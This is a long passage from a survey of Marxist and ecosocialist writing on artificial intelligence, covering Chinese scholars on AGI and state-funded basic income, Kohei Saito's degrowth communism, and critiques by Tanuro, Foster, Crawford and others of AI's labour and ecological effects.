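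The fullest philosophical statement is *Historical Materialist Reflections on the Development of Artificial Intelligence*, by Lan Yang, who teaches at Renmin University in Beijing. It first appeared in a Chinese journal of Marxist studies at the end of 2025 and circulates in an unofficial English translation. Lan says Marx judged technology on a material scale, by how far it raises the power to produce, and on a scale of human relations, by whether it helps individuals develop freely and in a well-rounded way. A technology can score high on the first scale and low on the second, and Lan thinks this is what happens under private ownership.

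On the material scale, Lan follows Xi's list: AI lets skilled people combine their knowledge, takes over routine tasks, coordinates tools and machines, and turns data and newly designed materials into things that people can work on. Lan calls AGI "a revolutionary leap in technology" but doesn't say when it might arrive or how a society would adjust to it. Most of the article's practical advice concerns training, employment, data and regulation, which are problems of current AI.

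On the second scale, Lan finds a "deep compatibility" between AI and socialism. Lan mostly cites features of the Chinese system as its constitution and leaders describe it: public ownership as the mainstay of the economy, limits on the "disorderly expansion" of capital, and policies for jobs and social security. But Lan's test can also count against AI in China. Lan lists algorithmic monitoring of workers among the harms of capitalism, and in 2020 the Chinese magazine Renwu documented how delivery platforms kept shortening the time they allowed couriers, who ran red lights to keep up. A defender can reply that regulators later intervened, but that is a point in favor of regulation, which governments elsewhere can also impose.

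### The general intellect and AGI

Chen Junkun's *Artificial Intelligence and the Realization of General Intelligence*, published in the same issue as Lan's article, returns to the Fragment on Machines. Chen, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, calls AI today's form of Marx's general intellect. Chen argues against the Italian philosopher Paolo Virno, who held that Marx looked for the general intellect too much in machines and too little in living people's language, imagination and habits of thought. Chen answers that AI now reproduces these activities as well. In Chen's view, intellect began in human beings but is not exclusive to them, and AGI would be the "singularity" at which a machine's range exceeds theirs.

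The knowledge Marx described is general in the sense that a whole society has accumulated it, whereas AGI is general in the sense that one system can do many different tasks. Chen connects the two senses by arguing that knowledge a society has pooled becomes usable in any situation. Large language models make this somewhat plausible, since developers train them on an enormous amount of human writing. But a library also contains pooled knowledge, and it can't perform tasks. Whether training on such knowledge produces general ability is a technical question that can't be settled from the Fragment.

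Chen's claims about AI are more cautious than the word "singularity" suggests. Chen writes that it may be too early to ask whether AI is a subject in its own right, that intelligent behaviour does not prove general intellect, and that having a body gives humans an advantage that is long-standing "though not eternal". Like Marx in the Fragment, Chen concludes that the hours AI saves become free time only under socialism.

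Wang Shuixing disagrees with part of this in *人工智能的马克思劳动价值论审思*, a 2021 article on AI and the labour theory of value. The theory holds that only human labour creates new value. A machine that took 1,000 hours to build and lasts for 1,000 shirts passes on one hour's worth of value to each shirt and adds nothing more. Wang therefore denies that AI creates value, and says that accepting the complete replacement of human labour by AI would mean denying the theory, and with it the foundations of classical Marxism.

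That gives a Marxist a reason to dislike the prospect, but it isn't evidence that the prospect is impossible. The theory doesn't strictly require Wang's conclusion either. Someone can hold that only labour creates value and also that machines may one day do all the work. Goods would still be plentiful, but they would have no value in Marx's sense, and profit would lose its source. Chen's reading of the Fragment suggests this outcome. Case, who is less attached to the theory, asks whether intelligent machines might provide creative input, and concludes that the more important promise is to get rid of commodities altogether.

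### A basic income from state companies

Among the Chinese authors, Yang Tianyu has the most concrete programme, set out in *The Distribution Paradox of Capitalist Intelligentization and Its Alternatives*. Yang starts from three effects that economists attribute to AI: wages fall as a share of income, skilled workers pull ahead of the unskilled, and jobs disappear in old industries while new ones appear elsewhere. Yang accepts that these effects are real but blames them on ownership, drawing on Marx's distinction between a machine and the way people use it.

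Yang argues that capitalist governments can't correct AI's effects without cutting into profits, because a shorter working day reduces surplus labour and a basic income needs higher taxes. More and more people also work in short, scattered jobs that traditional labour protections don't cover. China, by contrast, has large state-owned companies whose profits belong in principle to everyone. The state could pay these out as a basic income, top up the social insurance of casual workers, and finance people's inventions in return for a share of the proceeds. If AI caused unemployment, the party could order every firm to shorten the working day.

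State ownership is an advantage here, because a government that already owns companies doesn't have to tax or seize them first. But the amount available to distribute is small. Yang reports that nearly half the spending in the state capital operations budget, which receives the state's dividends from its companies, already goes to social security and public welfare. China's Ministry of Finance put that budget's 2024 revenue at about 680 billion yuan, or a little under 500 yuan per person. State companies earn several times what they pay into the budget, so the government could distribute more, but the companies would then have less to invest. AI would have to raise their profits enormously before the dividend could replace a wage.

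Yang's claim about working hours concerns what the party could do if necessary. So far the party has made little use of this power. People employed in Chinese enterprises worked an average of about 49 hours a week in 2024, according to the National Bureau of Statistics. Yang also argues that a basic income under capitalism would make people idle, because investors would take most of what their creative work earned. In Yang's own scheme, the state is the investor and also takes a share, but it returns the money to citizens. The scheme's success therefore depends on how far citizens can make the state return it.

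Chen Mingsheng (2024) reaches a similar policy in *人工智能发展、生产方式变化与全体人民共同富裕的实现*, but whereas Yang thinks existing ownership determines how AI affects incomes, Chen Mingsheng thinks AI will change ownership. Chen Mingsheng expects automated production to tie the economy more closely together, giving public ownership a competitive advantage, so that its share gradually rises and a basic income becomes feasible. This resembles Cohen's primacy thesis, since relations of production spread because they suit the technology. The early evidence is not very favourable, since DeepSeek, whose models Chen Junkun cites as representative of recent progress, grew out of a private hedge fund.

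### State, market, unions and growth

The Chinese authors believe the party has already taken power on the workers' behalf, so they don't need to find a class able to take it. No one else in this camp has this answer to Levine and Wright. The Chinese authors are also confident that people will stay in control of AI, at least under socialism. It is unclear, though, why the party would keep sharing the gains if production no longer depended on workers. Yang relies on the party's leadership and its commitment to "common prosperity", its term for a fairer distribution of growing wealth. The Western authors rely on voters, unions or a broad movement, and they have the harder task of winning power first.

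These Marxists share no common position on markets, even within China. Sun says in the 2021 article *智能社会* that AI makes public ownership, a planned economy and distribution according to need possible, but that communism will not arrive until people abolish capitalist private ownership. Wang argues in *The Internal Logic of Intelligent Society, a Community with a Shared Future* that AI can reach its full potential only where the state owns all the means of production, including public data. Wang adds that a society with exploitation does not deserve the name "intelligent society", which rules out a capitalist one by definition.

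Zhou and Yang (2025), in *人工智能赋能新质生产力*, want a market in data, open-source development, and a state that concentrates national resources on chosen technologies while firms compete. They acknowledge shortages of computing power and barriers to sharing data. Their programme is much closer to current Chinese policy than Sun's, and it would leave a large private sector in place. Liu and Li (2025), in *人工智能时代劳动解放的限度与效度*, see open-source communities as a form of resistance to capital's monopoly of knowledge, but doubt that these communities can break capital's control of the technology.

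The camp disagrees about unions along national lines. Huber's strategy requires unions that can stop production against the wishes of employers and the government. Williams and Srnicek want unions to spend less effort on saving jobs and more on winning shorter hours. Yang points to wage negotiations that the All-China Federation of Trade Unions promoted at 12 leading platform companies, covering 17.8 million workers, far more platform workers than Western unions have reached. But the federation works under the party's leadership and is the only one that Chinese law permits, and the constitution has not included a right to strike since 1982. If the party and the workers disagreed about AI, the federation would represent the workers poorly.

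These writers also disagree about how much growth is needed. Williams and Srnicek need enough automation to make most work optional, which is compatible with a fairly modest standard of living. Bastani promises luxury for everyone and looks to asteroids for the raw materials. Lan welcomes AI for extending human reach into "the deep earth, deep sea, and deep space". Wang is more concerned with poor countries, some of which suffer from too little development, and would let each choose an AI policy that suits its level of development. Few socialists would object to growth in those countries. Huber and Phillips also defend industrial growth in rich countries, which is where they disagree with Saito.

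## Kohei Saito's case for degrowth communism

Huber and Phillips want workers to take over large-scale industry and expand it. Kohei Saito, probably their best-known Marxist opponent, thinks a socialist society that did this would keep damaging the planet. Saito, who teaches philosophy at the University of Tokyo, was fairly hopeful about technology until the Fukushima nuclear disaster of 2011. He makes his case in *Slow Down* (published in Japanese in 2020), which sold over half a million copies in Japan, and in the more scholarly *Marx in the Anthropocene* (2022). The Anthropocene is a name for the present age, in which human activity is the main cause of change in the earth's systems.

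Both books are mainly about growth and machinery in general. Saito has discussed AI mostly in later essays and interviews, where he builds on the books' account of how Marx changed his mind.

### Three stages in Marx's thought

Saito divides Marx's career into three stages. In the 1840s and 1850s, Marx expected capitalist industry to prepare the way for socialism and gave little thought to nature's limits. In the 1860s, while studying Liebig on soil, he still wanted growth but wanted it to be sustainable. In the 1870s and early 1880s, he abandoned the goal of growth, a position Saito calls degrowth communism. By then, Saito claims, Marx had "consciously discarded historical materialism", the theory of history in the 1859 Preface. Royle (2024), in *Marx Against Techno-Optimism*, finds this claim extraordinary because people sometimes use "historical materialism" as another name for Marxism.

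Saito takes his picture of the early Marx largely from Cohen. In *Was Karl Marx a Degrowth Communist?*, a critique in the socialist magazine Monthly Review, Napoletano objects that most Marxists regard Cohen's version as a caricature, and that relying on it makes Marx's later views look like a sharper break than they were. The objection has some merit, since Marx was already writing about "destructive forces" in 1845–46, when he was supposedly still a productivist.

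### The productive forces of capital

The middle stage contains Saito's main argument about machines. Suppose twenty cabinetmakers each make whole cabinets alone. An employer brings them under one roof, and they get more done because they can share equipment and lift heavy pieces together. The gain comes from their cooperation, but it looks like capital's contribution because the employer assembled the group. Next the employer divides the job, so that one man only cuts joints and another only varnishes, and after some years none of them can make a whole cabinet. Finally a machine cuts the joints and sets the pace for everyone else. Each step raises output per worker but leaves the workers less able to produce anything without the firm.

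Marx called powers that arise in this way the productive forces of capital. In Saito's words, their increase "subordinates workers to the command of capital more effectively". Saito thinks this process, real subsumption, undermines the Preface's account of fettering. If employers' command over workers is part of how the productive forces are organised, a revolution has much less to set free. Saito concludes that such forces cannot be the material basis of socialism and must "disappear together with the capitalist mode of production". He accepts that productivity may fall as a result.

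Royle thinks Saito gives up too much. Employers who bring workers together also make it easier for them to form unions, so the same change can strengthen both employers and workers. She would separate productive forces that are wholly harmful, like the expansion of fossil fuels, from those that would be useful in any society that shared them fairly, like the knowledge of how to cure a disease. Napoletano argues that socialists would mostly have to change the productive forces they inherit, and that these forces and the relations of production can shape each other without either always coming first.

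Saito's argument works best for the division of labour and for machines that set the pace of work. It works much less well for knowledge, because a vaccine protects people no matter who controls the laboratory. Saito himself doesn't apply the argument to everything. In *Slow Down* he borrows a distinction from the French writer André Gorz between "open" technologies, which people can share and govern together, and technologies that lock them into dependence on a few experts. His main example of the second kind is nuclear power. In *What gives meaning to our lives is not work, but free time* (2025), an interview with the Catalan newspaper Ara, he says that people need large-scale systems like public transport and the internet. He therefore seems to think a socialist society would have to examine each technology before keeping it, presumably including AI.

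### Did Marx become a degrowth communist?

After 1868, Marx published little and filled notebooks with extracts on natural science and communal societies. Saito sees these studies as one project. His evidence starts with a letter to Engels of March 1868, in which Marx found a "socialist tendency" in both Georg Ludwig von Maurer, who wrote about early German village communities, and Karl Fraas, who wrote about how careless farming damages land. Saito infers that Marx had begun to link equality with sustainability. Marx later read the American anthropologist Lewis Henry Morgan and came across ancient Germanic communes that, according to Saito, repeated the same cycle of production every year. Saito believes Marx saw in these communes, and in the Russian commune of the Zasulich drafts, the principle of an economy that does not grow.

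Napoletano checks these passages and finds very little support for this. In the letter, Marx discusses Maurer and Fraas separately, and they have in common only that neither was aware of the tendency. In the drafts, Marx hoped that the Russian commune would adopt machine-assisted farming. Saito's evidence that Marx had already reversed the order of forces and relations by 1867 is part of one sentence in the preface to *Capital*, where Marx mentions the relations of production but not the forces. Saito grants that this could look like a "minor philological quibble".

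Marx briefly names real subsumption in *Capital*'s discussion of absolute and relative surplus value, so Napoletano overreaches on one detail when he says that no edition from Marx's or Engels's lifetime dealt with it.

The text hardest to reconcile with Saito's reading is the *Critique of the Gotha Programme* (1875), which falls in Marx's supposed degrowth stage. Marx says there that people can receive according to their needs only after the productive forces "have also increased with the all-round development of the individual". Saito replies that by productive forces Marx now meant people's freedom to develop at work rather than output, and that the abundance Marx goes on to mention would come from shared resources that capitalism had taken away. The sentence allows this reading, since it ties the productive forces to the individual's development. But Marx says nothing there about producing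 less, and a reader who did not already believe in the break in Marx's thought would be unlikely to find it in this passage.

Royle objects instead that Marx could not have taken a position on economic growth, because governments made it their central aim only in the mid-twentieth century. Marx blamed the drive to accumulate profit and treated the growing use of materials as one of its effects.

Saito has since softened his claim that Marx ended up as a degrowth communist. In a May 2026 interview, *Marx in an Age of Breakdown* (Prosser 2026), he says that "we can debate" the point, but that socialism and degrowth must converge anyway because of the ecological crisis. This concession reduces his authority among Marxists somewhat, but it doesn't weaken the case for degrowth, which depends on facts about energy and materials that aren't in Marx's notebooks.

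### What would shrink and what would grow

*Slow Down* proposes five changes. People would produce things for their usefulness rather than for profit, work fewer hours, stop confining anyone to one monotonous task, decide democratically how to produce, and prioritize essential work such as care. Saito expects democratic decisions to slow production, which he considers an advantage.

He is more specific in the interview *Kohei Saito* (2023), with the Green European Journal. He would ban private jets, cruise ships, gigantic houses and dirty industries, cut back advertising, tax the rich and cap incomes. People would commute by bus and tram and no longer fly abroad for a weekend. Medical care, transport, housing, water and electricity would be free for everyone. He calls this "radical abundance", a phrase he takes from the anthropologist Jason Hickel. He also wants massive investment in renewable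 energy, and wants rich countries to consume less, partly so that poorer ones have room to develop.

Saito would cut the working week to four days at once and later, "with technologies", to three days or about 25 hours. This fits awkwardly with his argument about the productive forces of capital. If people worked 25 hours instead of 40 and produced the same amount per hour, total output would fall by more than a third. Keeping it level would require 60 per cent more output per hour. Saito does not want to keep it level, and cutting luxuries, advertising and useless office work would save some labour. But care work and free public services need many hours of labour, and his other reforms might lower productivity. If AI could safely take over dull tasks, Saito would have a reason to use it under his own programme.

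Like Cohen, Saito argues that capitalist firms use gains in efficiency to increase output instead of free time. This is a reason to change how people use the gains, but it doesn't settle whether more efficient machines would be welcome after that change.

It is also unclear what kind of growth Saito rejects. In *Marx in the Anthropocene* he says that growth is neither sustainable nor desirable "even in socialism". Napoletano points out that growth could mean a rise in national income, in the energy and materials that pass through an economy, or in productivity. Ecosocialists don't treat national income as a goal. Using more energy and materials may be right in some periods but not others. Higher productivity can mean shorter working hours and less waste, which a society that is shrinking its economy needs as much as any other.

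Saito answers in the Prosser interview that growth has always come with rising use of energy and resources, and would under socialism too. The historical link is strong, but weaker for some kinds of damage than for others. Britain roughly halved its territorial greenhouse gas emissions between 1990 and 2023 while its economy grew, although part of that reduction came from importing goods it used to make. Raising output without using more materials overall has proved harder.

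Other ecosocialists share Saito's goal but disagree about how to reach it. In *Critical comments on Kohei Saito's view of ‘degrowth communism’*, published in Links, the biologist David Schwartzman argues that solar and wind power, public transport, affordable green housing, health care and education should grow first, while the military, fossil fuels, cars and mega-mansions shrink. Replacing coal requires building solar panels and wind turbines first, and poor countries need more energy than they have now. Saito worries about the metals this takes, but Schwartzman replies that a society with plenty of clean power could recycle the metal in old weapons and oil equipment and replace scarce elements with common ones, such as lithium with sodium in batteries.

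Since Saito also wants more renewable energy and more public services, the two lists overlap a good deal. They disagree mostly about the total, which Schwartzman would let rise during the transition if necessary. Saito's principle appears to forbid that, at least in rich countries.

### Workers and the question of power

In their 2024 Jacobin review, *Kohei Saito's "Start From Scratch" Degrowth Communism*, Huber and Phillips predict political disaster for socialists and environmentalists if either took Saito seriously. They point out that workers in rich countries have had four decades of public spending cuts, insecure jobs and, in many sectors, stagnant or falling wages, and that about 60 per cent of Americans live pay cheque to pay cheque. Saito tells these same people to give up an "extravagant lifestyle" and describes them as "coddled by the invisibility of our lifestyle's costs". Huber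 has elsewhere called degrowth a "kind of austerity", and would rather build heat pumps and nuclear reactors on a large scale.

Saito can say that he would lower people's bills before he lowered their incomes. In the Ara interview, he argues that people could choose to work less if rents fell and public transport were free, and that governments would have to act first because anyone who cuts their hours alone becomes poorer. A low-paid tenant might prefer this to a pay rise, but they would have to trust that the services would arrive before their income fell, and the phrases that Huber and Phillips quote are unlikely to win that trust. Saito admits part of the problem in Links' *Kohei Saito on degrowth, Marx and the future of the left*, an interview at a degrowth conference in Zagreb, where he says that the working class is not very attracted to the idea at present.

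*Slow Down* looks to city governments, care workers, farmers' movements and climate activists to bring about degrowth, and cites the political scientist Erica Chenoweth's finding that nonviolent campaigns rarely fail once 3.5 per cent of the population takes part. Chenoweth mainly studied attempts to bring down governments or win independence, which are much narrower aims than replacing an economic system. Royle considers strategy the weakest part of degrowth and thinks Huber handles it better, although she doesn't share his enthusiasm for nuclear power.

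AI might change this comparison. If machines replaced workers, Saito's coalition would lose less power than Huber's unions because it never relied mainly on strikes, but it already has less power than they do. Neither Saito nor Huber has analyzed this scenario.

### What Saito says about AI

In the 2023 interview, Saito allowed that democratic planning "might use artificial intelligence". He is much more hostile in *Techno-Capitalism and the Perfect Dictatorship*, an essay for Georgetown University. He writes there that Marx's dream of a technological utopia has not come true and that technical progress looks increasingly "reactionary", destroying both society and the planet. The rest of the essay is about who rules, with very little on the planet.

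Saito argues that the owners of digital platforms, whom he calls "cloudalists", have become a new ruling class that lives by extracting data and rent. He is puzzled that productivity in the rich countries grows slowly despite rapid technological progress, and that movements against capitalism seem to be disappearing even as inequality gets worse. He blames the slow productivity growth on the concentration of capital in a few hands.

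He explains the second by arguing that the platforms steer people who believe they are free. People hand over data all day, phrase their messages so that an AI can respond more easily, trust what it tells them and adjust their behavior. The owners can then use algorithms and nudges to shape what people want. Dictators in the past had to display their power, which gave their opponents a target. In the system Saito describes, everything runs so smoothly that nobody can find where to resist, and he expects it to end in a totalitarian regime that looks free.

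The claim about productivity can be tested with economic data, but the claim about steering is harder to check. Saito names no company or government that has brought a population under control in this way, and if the people affected do not notice, their own reports can't be evidence against the claim. Some people clearly do notice, such as the Chinese delivery couriers, who knew what was pushing them to run red lights.

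The essay also changes the older argument, in which the employer's machine in the cabinetmakers' workshop both raised output and tightened control. The platforms in the essay tighten control but add little output, and their owners get rich by charging for access to what other people do. If that is right, AI is hardly a productive force, and whether socialists should inherit it is a much less interesting question. But if AI raises productivity a great deal, Saito would have to return to the workshop argument.

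Saito returned to AI in the May 2026 interview with Prosser, this time also discussing its physical requirements. Chips need rare metals, and data centres use enormous amounts of electricity and water. He says this is why the United States and other countries are investing in new power stations, including nuclear ones. He also used reification to restate his charge of domination. Reification is Marx's term for the way relations between people take the form of relations between things and gain power over those people. Someone who has read *Capital* and hates capitalism still has to earn money. In the same way, he says, algorithms embody relations of property and monopoly but appear to be neutral technical objects.

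This version is more convincing than the essay, because it doesn't require anyone to be fooled. A courier can see exactly what the algorithm is doing and still have to obey it to get paid. It also suggests a remedy, since changing who owns the platform and sets its rules could change what the courier must do. Saito doubts that nationalisation alone would be enough, because in the Soviet Union bureaucrats replaced the owners and the pressure to grow remained.

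Saito writes that AI and algorithms make the decisions and people follow, but the danger he describes comes from the elites who direct the systems. In these pieces, he does not discuss AGI or an AI that escapes its owners' control.

### After progress

In *Writing a book on communism in the 21st century* (Saito, 2025), a Georgetown essay from March, Saito wonders whether an "end of progress" has begun. By September, in his other Georgetown essay, *The End of Progress* (Saito, 2025), he is sure that it has. He recalls the hopes that greeted *Slow Down* and says that war, genocide and right-wing populism have since overtaken them. He thinks the world has lost the stable climate in which civilisations grew up, and he expects lasting scarcity instead of abundance, with a possible loss of rights and freedoms. He argues that socialists must build the new society in the ruins left by capitalism,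 and that their aim is now to adapt in order to survive, no longer to achieve full emancipation.

Saito's case rests partly on a doubtful claim that temperatures would go on rising even if carbon dioxide emissions fell to zero at once. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change concluded in 2021 that warming would roughly stop in that case, although it would not reverse for a long time and the seas would keep rising. Saito is right that much damage is now unavoidable, but the difference matters for his conclusion because every tonne of carbon that people avoid emitting still limits the harm.

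Saito keeps some hope, writing that people can still abolish exploitation, patriarchy and racism. He argues that society should turn from forces of production to "forces of reproduction", meaning care and mutual aid. He says the change has to come from below, and that philosophers, technocrats and politicians cannot dictate it.

Saito develops the idea in *Dark Socialism*, published in Japan in 2026. In the Prosser interview, he says the best outcome left is "socialism in barbarism", a way to protect democracy and equality while disasters continue. According to *Kommunismus minus Utopie*, a review in the German newspaper *analyse & kritik*, he now argues for a socialist variant of a green war economy. This gives the state a far larger role than it had in *Slow Down*, which emphasised cities and cooperatives. Yet in the interview he criticises the Swedish writer Andreas Malm's "war communism"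 and says that coercive state power cannot solve the climate crisis by itself. He told Ara in late 2025 that he was working on how small-scale changes and state action fit together.

Marxists most often welcome AI because they expect machines to deliver plenty. Giving up progress removes that reason, since it means expecting scarcity to be permanent. It may also create a new reason. Adapting to a hotter climate takes sea walls, cooling, new crops and better forecasts, and a productivist could say that people in the ruins will need productive forces more than ever. A government that rations food and power also has to know who needs what and where the stocks are, and Saito was once willing to consider AI for this sort of planning. The government would have to collect much of that information from its citizens, and Saito himself argues in his account of the platforms that whoever holds such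 data can use it to rule them.

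## Ecosocialist critiques of AI

Several writers who share Saito's ecological concerns have made AI their main subject. The widest-ranging text is *Theses for an ecosocialist critique of artificial intelligence* by Daniel Tanuro, a Belgian agricultural engineer and activist, which appeared in English on the Links website. Its 32 theses, which Tanuro offers for debate, mainly concern generative AI, which produces text and images.

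### Skill, control and jobs

Tanuro bases his argument about work on Marx's account of the factory, where machines dominate the workers whose skill they have taken over. Marx called machines dead labour because they contain work people did earlier, and contrasted them with the living labour of workers. Tanuro writes that this critique "applies perfectly to AI", which in his view extends real subsumption to offices, services and creative professions.

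To take an example that Tanuro does not use, a company might train a model on translators' work, then pay a translator by the word to correct the model's drafts. She still needs her skill, but the company now decides how she works and can replace her more easily. Tanuro adds that software can set the order of tasks, time each one, track workers' locations and penalise them remotely. He concludes that AI makes work more intense instead of lighter.

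Tanuro sees the same process outside work, where he says AI deskills the "art of living". In his account, people confide in a chatbot that seems to sympathise and come to depend on it, and the company can later charge them for it. He also warns that, if some research is correct, AI propaganda might encourage rigid thinking that people then pass on biologically to their descendants. This claim has much less support, because the evidence for such inheritance in humans is thin.

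Tanuro's forecasts about growth and jobs are hard to reconcile. He cites projections that AI will raise productivity by between 0.07 and 0.7 per cent a year for ten years, which he considers too little to start a long boom. Yet he also expects AI to destroy jobs that new kinds of work will probably not replace. Even the highest projection would let firms produce the same output with only about 7 per cent less labour after a decade. If AI itself causes mass unemployment, the projections must be too low, and AI might then do more for growth than he allows. He also argues separately against a boom on the grounds that people could not afford the additional goods after forty years of wage austerity.

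Tanuro also argues that AI is not intelligent and cannot become intelligent. He thinks intelligence grows out of a living body, emotions, society and contact with the rest of nature, whereas AI only projects patterns from the past. Lohmann (2026), in *Labour, Machines and Energy in Capital’s Ecology*, also starts from living and dead labour, and dismisses as propaganda the claim that larger models might lead to AGI. Tanuro is right by his own definition, but AI can still produce new results, such as AlphaFold 2's predictions of many protein structures that nobody had determined. The argument about work doesn't depend on whether AI is intelligent, since power looms displaced weavers without being intelligent.

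### Why common ownership would not be enough

Tanuro expects a change of ownership to fix only some of AI's faults, whereas many Marxists who welcome AI expect it to fix most of them. A data centre needs the same electricity and water whoever owns it, so collective property would not by itself bring AI within ecological limits. He therefore also wants a planned degrowth of global material production. A public owner might want less computing, because it would not have to outspend rivals or sell advertisements. Tanuro's wording allows for this, since he says only that collective property "in itself" would not suffice.

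His other reason is that neural networks, he writes, cannot distinguish truth from falsehood, whatever the relations of production. Children acquire the idea of truth by living with other people, which AI does not do. Companies therefore pay thousands of people low wages to instil values in it that reflect the employers' outlook. But this last fault depends on ownership, because a different owner could choose different values.

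Tanuro would also keep some AI, since he thinks "specific AIs" could take over tedious tasks in education, health and the care of ecosystems in a non-capitalist world. A program that finds tumours on scans is usually a neural network, like a chatbot, and does not understand what a tumour is. If he would keep that program, he cannot rule AI out solely because it cannot recognise truth. His best answer is probably that doctors can check the program's results against biopsies, whereas nobody can check everything a general chatbot tells millions of people.

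For now, he wants society to take AI research away from companies, ban AI from art, literature, the army and the police, and keep staffed counters in public offices. He supports a moratorium on new data centres, a union veto over AI at work, and shorter hours without pay cuts instead of dismissals. He also wants the left to ban smartphones from its meetings and revive printed journals.

Unlike Saito, who sees the owners of platforms as a new ruling class, Tanuro insists that digital capitalism is not feudalism, because its rents come from value that workers create, including workers in mines and refineries. He therefore wants unions to organise the whole supply chain. This answers Levine and Wright better than Saito does, since a strike at a mine or a chip factory could hurt AI companies even after AI had replaced their office staff. Organising these workers would be difficult, though, because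 they live in many countries, some of which ban independent unions.

### AI as a metabolic rift

Foster, whose *Marx's Ecology* helped establish the idea of the metabolic rift, applies that idea to AI in *The Fetishism of AI*, which Monthly Review published in May 2026. Fetishism is Marx's term for treating a social relationship as if it were a property of a thing. For Foster, people fetishise AI when they think nobody can stop or redirect it, although a handful of companies decide how it develops. Citing Bloomberg, he reports that Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta made $150 billion in capital investments in 2022 and planned $650 billion for 2026. They could not have expanded so quickly from profits alone, and he considers the boom a debt-financed bubble. In October he returned to the subject in *Marxian Ecology and the Critique of AI Capital*, where he predicts worldwide disorder rather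 than a stable new age of capitalism.

Foster takes the ecological argument from Kate Crawford, who works at Microsoft Research and the University of Southern California. Her book *Atlas of AI* (2021) traces the AI industry back to lithium mines, low-paid data workers and Amazon warehouses. In a lecture and the essay *Eating the Future*, both from 2025, she describes AI as a metabolism that takes things in, processes them and excretes waste.

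Crawford bases her argument on the loss of soil nutrients that Marx described. European countries replaced the nutrients with guano, nitrogen-rich bird droppings shipped from islands off Peru. Later they turned to synthetic fertiliser, which now disrupts the nitrogen and phosphorus cycles, so each solution moved the damage somewhere else. Crawford argues that AI companies open a new rift by putting minerals that formed over billions of years into chips that they use for a year or two. The companies also take in as much human writing, sound and imagery as they can. Their models produce low-quality material, known as slop, which gets into the data for later models and makes them worse, eventually causing "model collapse".

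The comparison with soil works well for minerals, because few of the metals in discarded chips return to use. It works less well for data. A crop removes nutrients from the soil, but copying a text leaves the original in place. Returning waste to the soil also helps keep it fertile, whereas training a model on its own output makes the model worse.

Foster goes too far when he predicts that AI systems will end up consuming themselves. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that models deteriorate when developers repeatedly train them mainly on the output of earlier models. But Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same year that keeping the original human data in the training set prevents this, so companies can manage the risk. Foster's prediction is also hard to reconcile with his warning that AI threatens tens of millions of American jobs.

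In another Monthly Review article, Li (2026) describes an "energy rift", meaning AI's demand for electricity, water and minerals. Every computation turns usable energy into waste heat, but Li attributes the amount of computing companies do to competition, not physics. A firm that limits its computing falls behind its rivals, and when better chips make computing cheaper, people use more of it. Li wants democratic control of data centres, research into needs such as public health instead of advertising, and a rule of "computing enough, rather than computing more".

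Li relies too heavily on entropy, roughly a measure of how much energy has lost its capacity to do work. Li writes that the planet has a "fixed entropy budget", but the earth constantly receives sunlight and radiates heat into space. Schwartzman has long made this objection to other ecological Marxists. Hospitals and wind turbines produce entropy too, so what matters in practice is how much carbon a use of computing emits, how much water and metal it uses, and what people get in return.

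### Foster's hope for China

Foster sees signs of a better approach in China. He writes that DeepSeek's model uses less energy than American chatbots and that Chinese developers focus more on factories, logistics and public services than on superintelligence. Companies that offer generative AI to the public must register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, check samples of their training data for discriminatory content and label deepfakes. Foster contrasts this with the United States, where he finds no meaningful federal regulation.

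He qualifies the praise by noting that Chinese data centres also use vast resources, robots displace Chinese workers and the armed forces use AI, and he calls the country's approach "clearly not sufficient". A larger problem is that the rules he describes cover content and personal rights, and none limits the electricity, water or minerals that AI uses. Even perfect enforcement would do nothing about the metabolic rift. The rules also give the state more control over information, since China's 2023 rules on generative AI require its output to uphold "core socialist values". Saito's worry about rulers who hold everyone's data applies to China as much as to California.

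Foster has written elsewhere that Chinese ecological Marxists strongly support ecological modernisation, the use of newer technology to repair environmental damage. Ecosocialists in the West have long criticised this idea, but Foster does not object to it as part of a wider change. Tanuro is more critical of China. He names Shenzhen alongside Silicon Valley among the world's "imperialist centres", and he rejects campism, the habit of siding with any state that opposes the West.

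### A productive force that turned destructive

Pröbsting classes AI as a destructive force without giving any figures on resource use. His argument, published on Links, is about who decides which technologies to develop. He says ruling classes pay for weapons because they want to win wars, oil companies suppressed alternatives to petrol cars for decades, and manufacturers could make light bulbs and phones that last much longer but would earn less. He argues that property relations increasingly deform the productive forces as they become outdated, and compares this to a plant in a box, which eventually has to stop growing, spread sideways or die back.

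This explains how a technology can advance and still become worse for most people, but it doesn't show that this is true of AI as a whole. Unlike a missile, which has one purpose, AI can be used to aim missiles or find tumours. Pröbsting also supports his argument that capitalism is in decay with Leon Trotsky's 1938 claim that the productive forces were stagnating, but capitalism grew faster in the three decades after the Second World War than in almost any other period.

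Pröbsting rejects Saito's politics because he thinks they lead to a popular front, an alliance of workers' parties with capitalist ones. He favors class struggle instead. In the passages he quotes, Marx blames private property for the destruction, so one could infer that AI would become productive again after a revolution. Tanuro would accept that only if the revolution also limited production.

### Rich and poor countries

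Michael Kwet's *Digital Degrowth* (2024) extends the critique to inequality between rich and poor countries. Kwet describes a digital colonialism in which American companies own the platforms, software and cloud services that other countries depend on, and collect money and data from those countries. In his view, breaking up or regulating these companies would leave most of that inequality in place. He wants to phase out intellectual property, bring infrastructure, platforms and data into common ownership, and keep the digital economy within planetary limits. He considers China a much weaker digital power abroad than the United States.

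This argument draws on the theory of unequal exchange, which holds that poor countries give up more labour or resources in trade than they get back for the same money. Foster mentions workers in Kenya who earned less than two dollars an hour for labelling abusive material for OpenAI. If an engineer in California earns $100 an hour (an illustrative figure), one hour of the engineer's pay buys more than fifty hours of their work. An economist might attribute part of this gap to training and productivity, but training does not explain why someone labelling the same material in California would earn roughly eight times as much as the Kenyan workers at the state's minimum wage.

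The ecological version of the theory concerns who gives up the materials and who lives with the waste. Li describes data centres in and near Chile's Atacama region that draw on scarce water needed by Indigenous communities and small farmers. Rich countries replace their servers every few years, and much of the discarded equipment ends up in West Africa and Asia, where people dismantle it in dangerous conditions. Li's main objection to adding up AI's global harms and benefits is that such communities may get very little of the benefit.

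### The economic alignment problem

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi et al., 2026) makes many of the same demands without drawing on Marx. O'Neill and colleagues work in ecological economics and in post-growth research, which rejects rising national income as a goal for rich countries. In AI research, the alignment problem is the difficulty of making AI systems act as people intend. O'Neill and colleagues argue that the economy is misaligned too, since it pursues growth even where this harms people and nature. They infer that AI developed in such an economy will have the same fault, because "we would be training the AI to pursue exponential growth".

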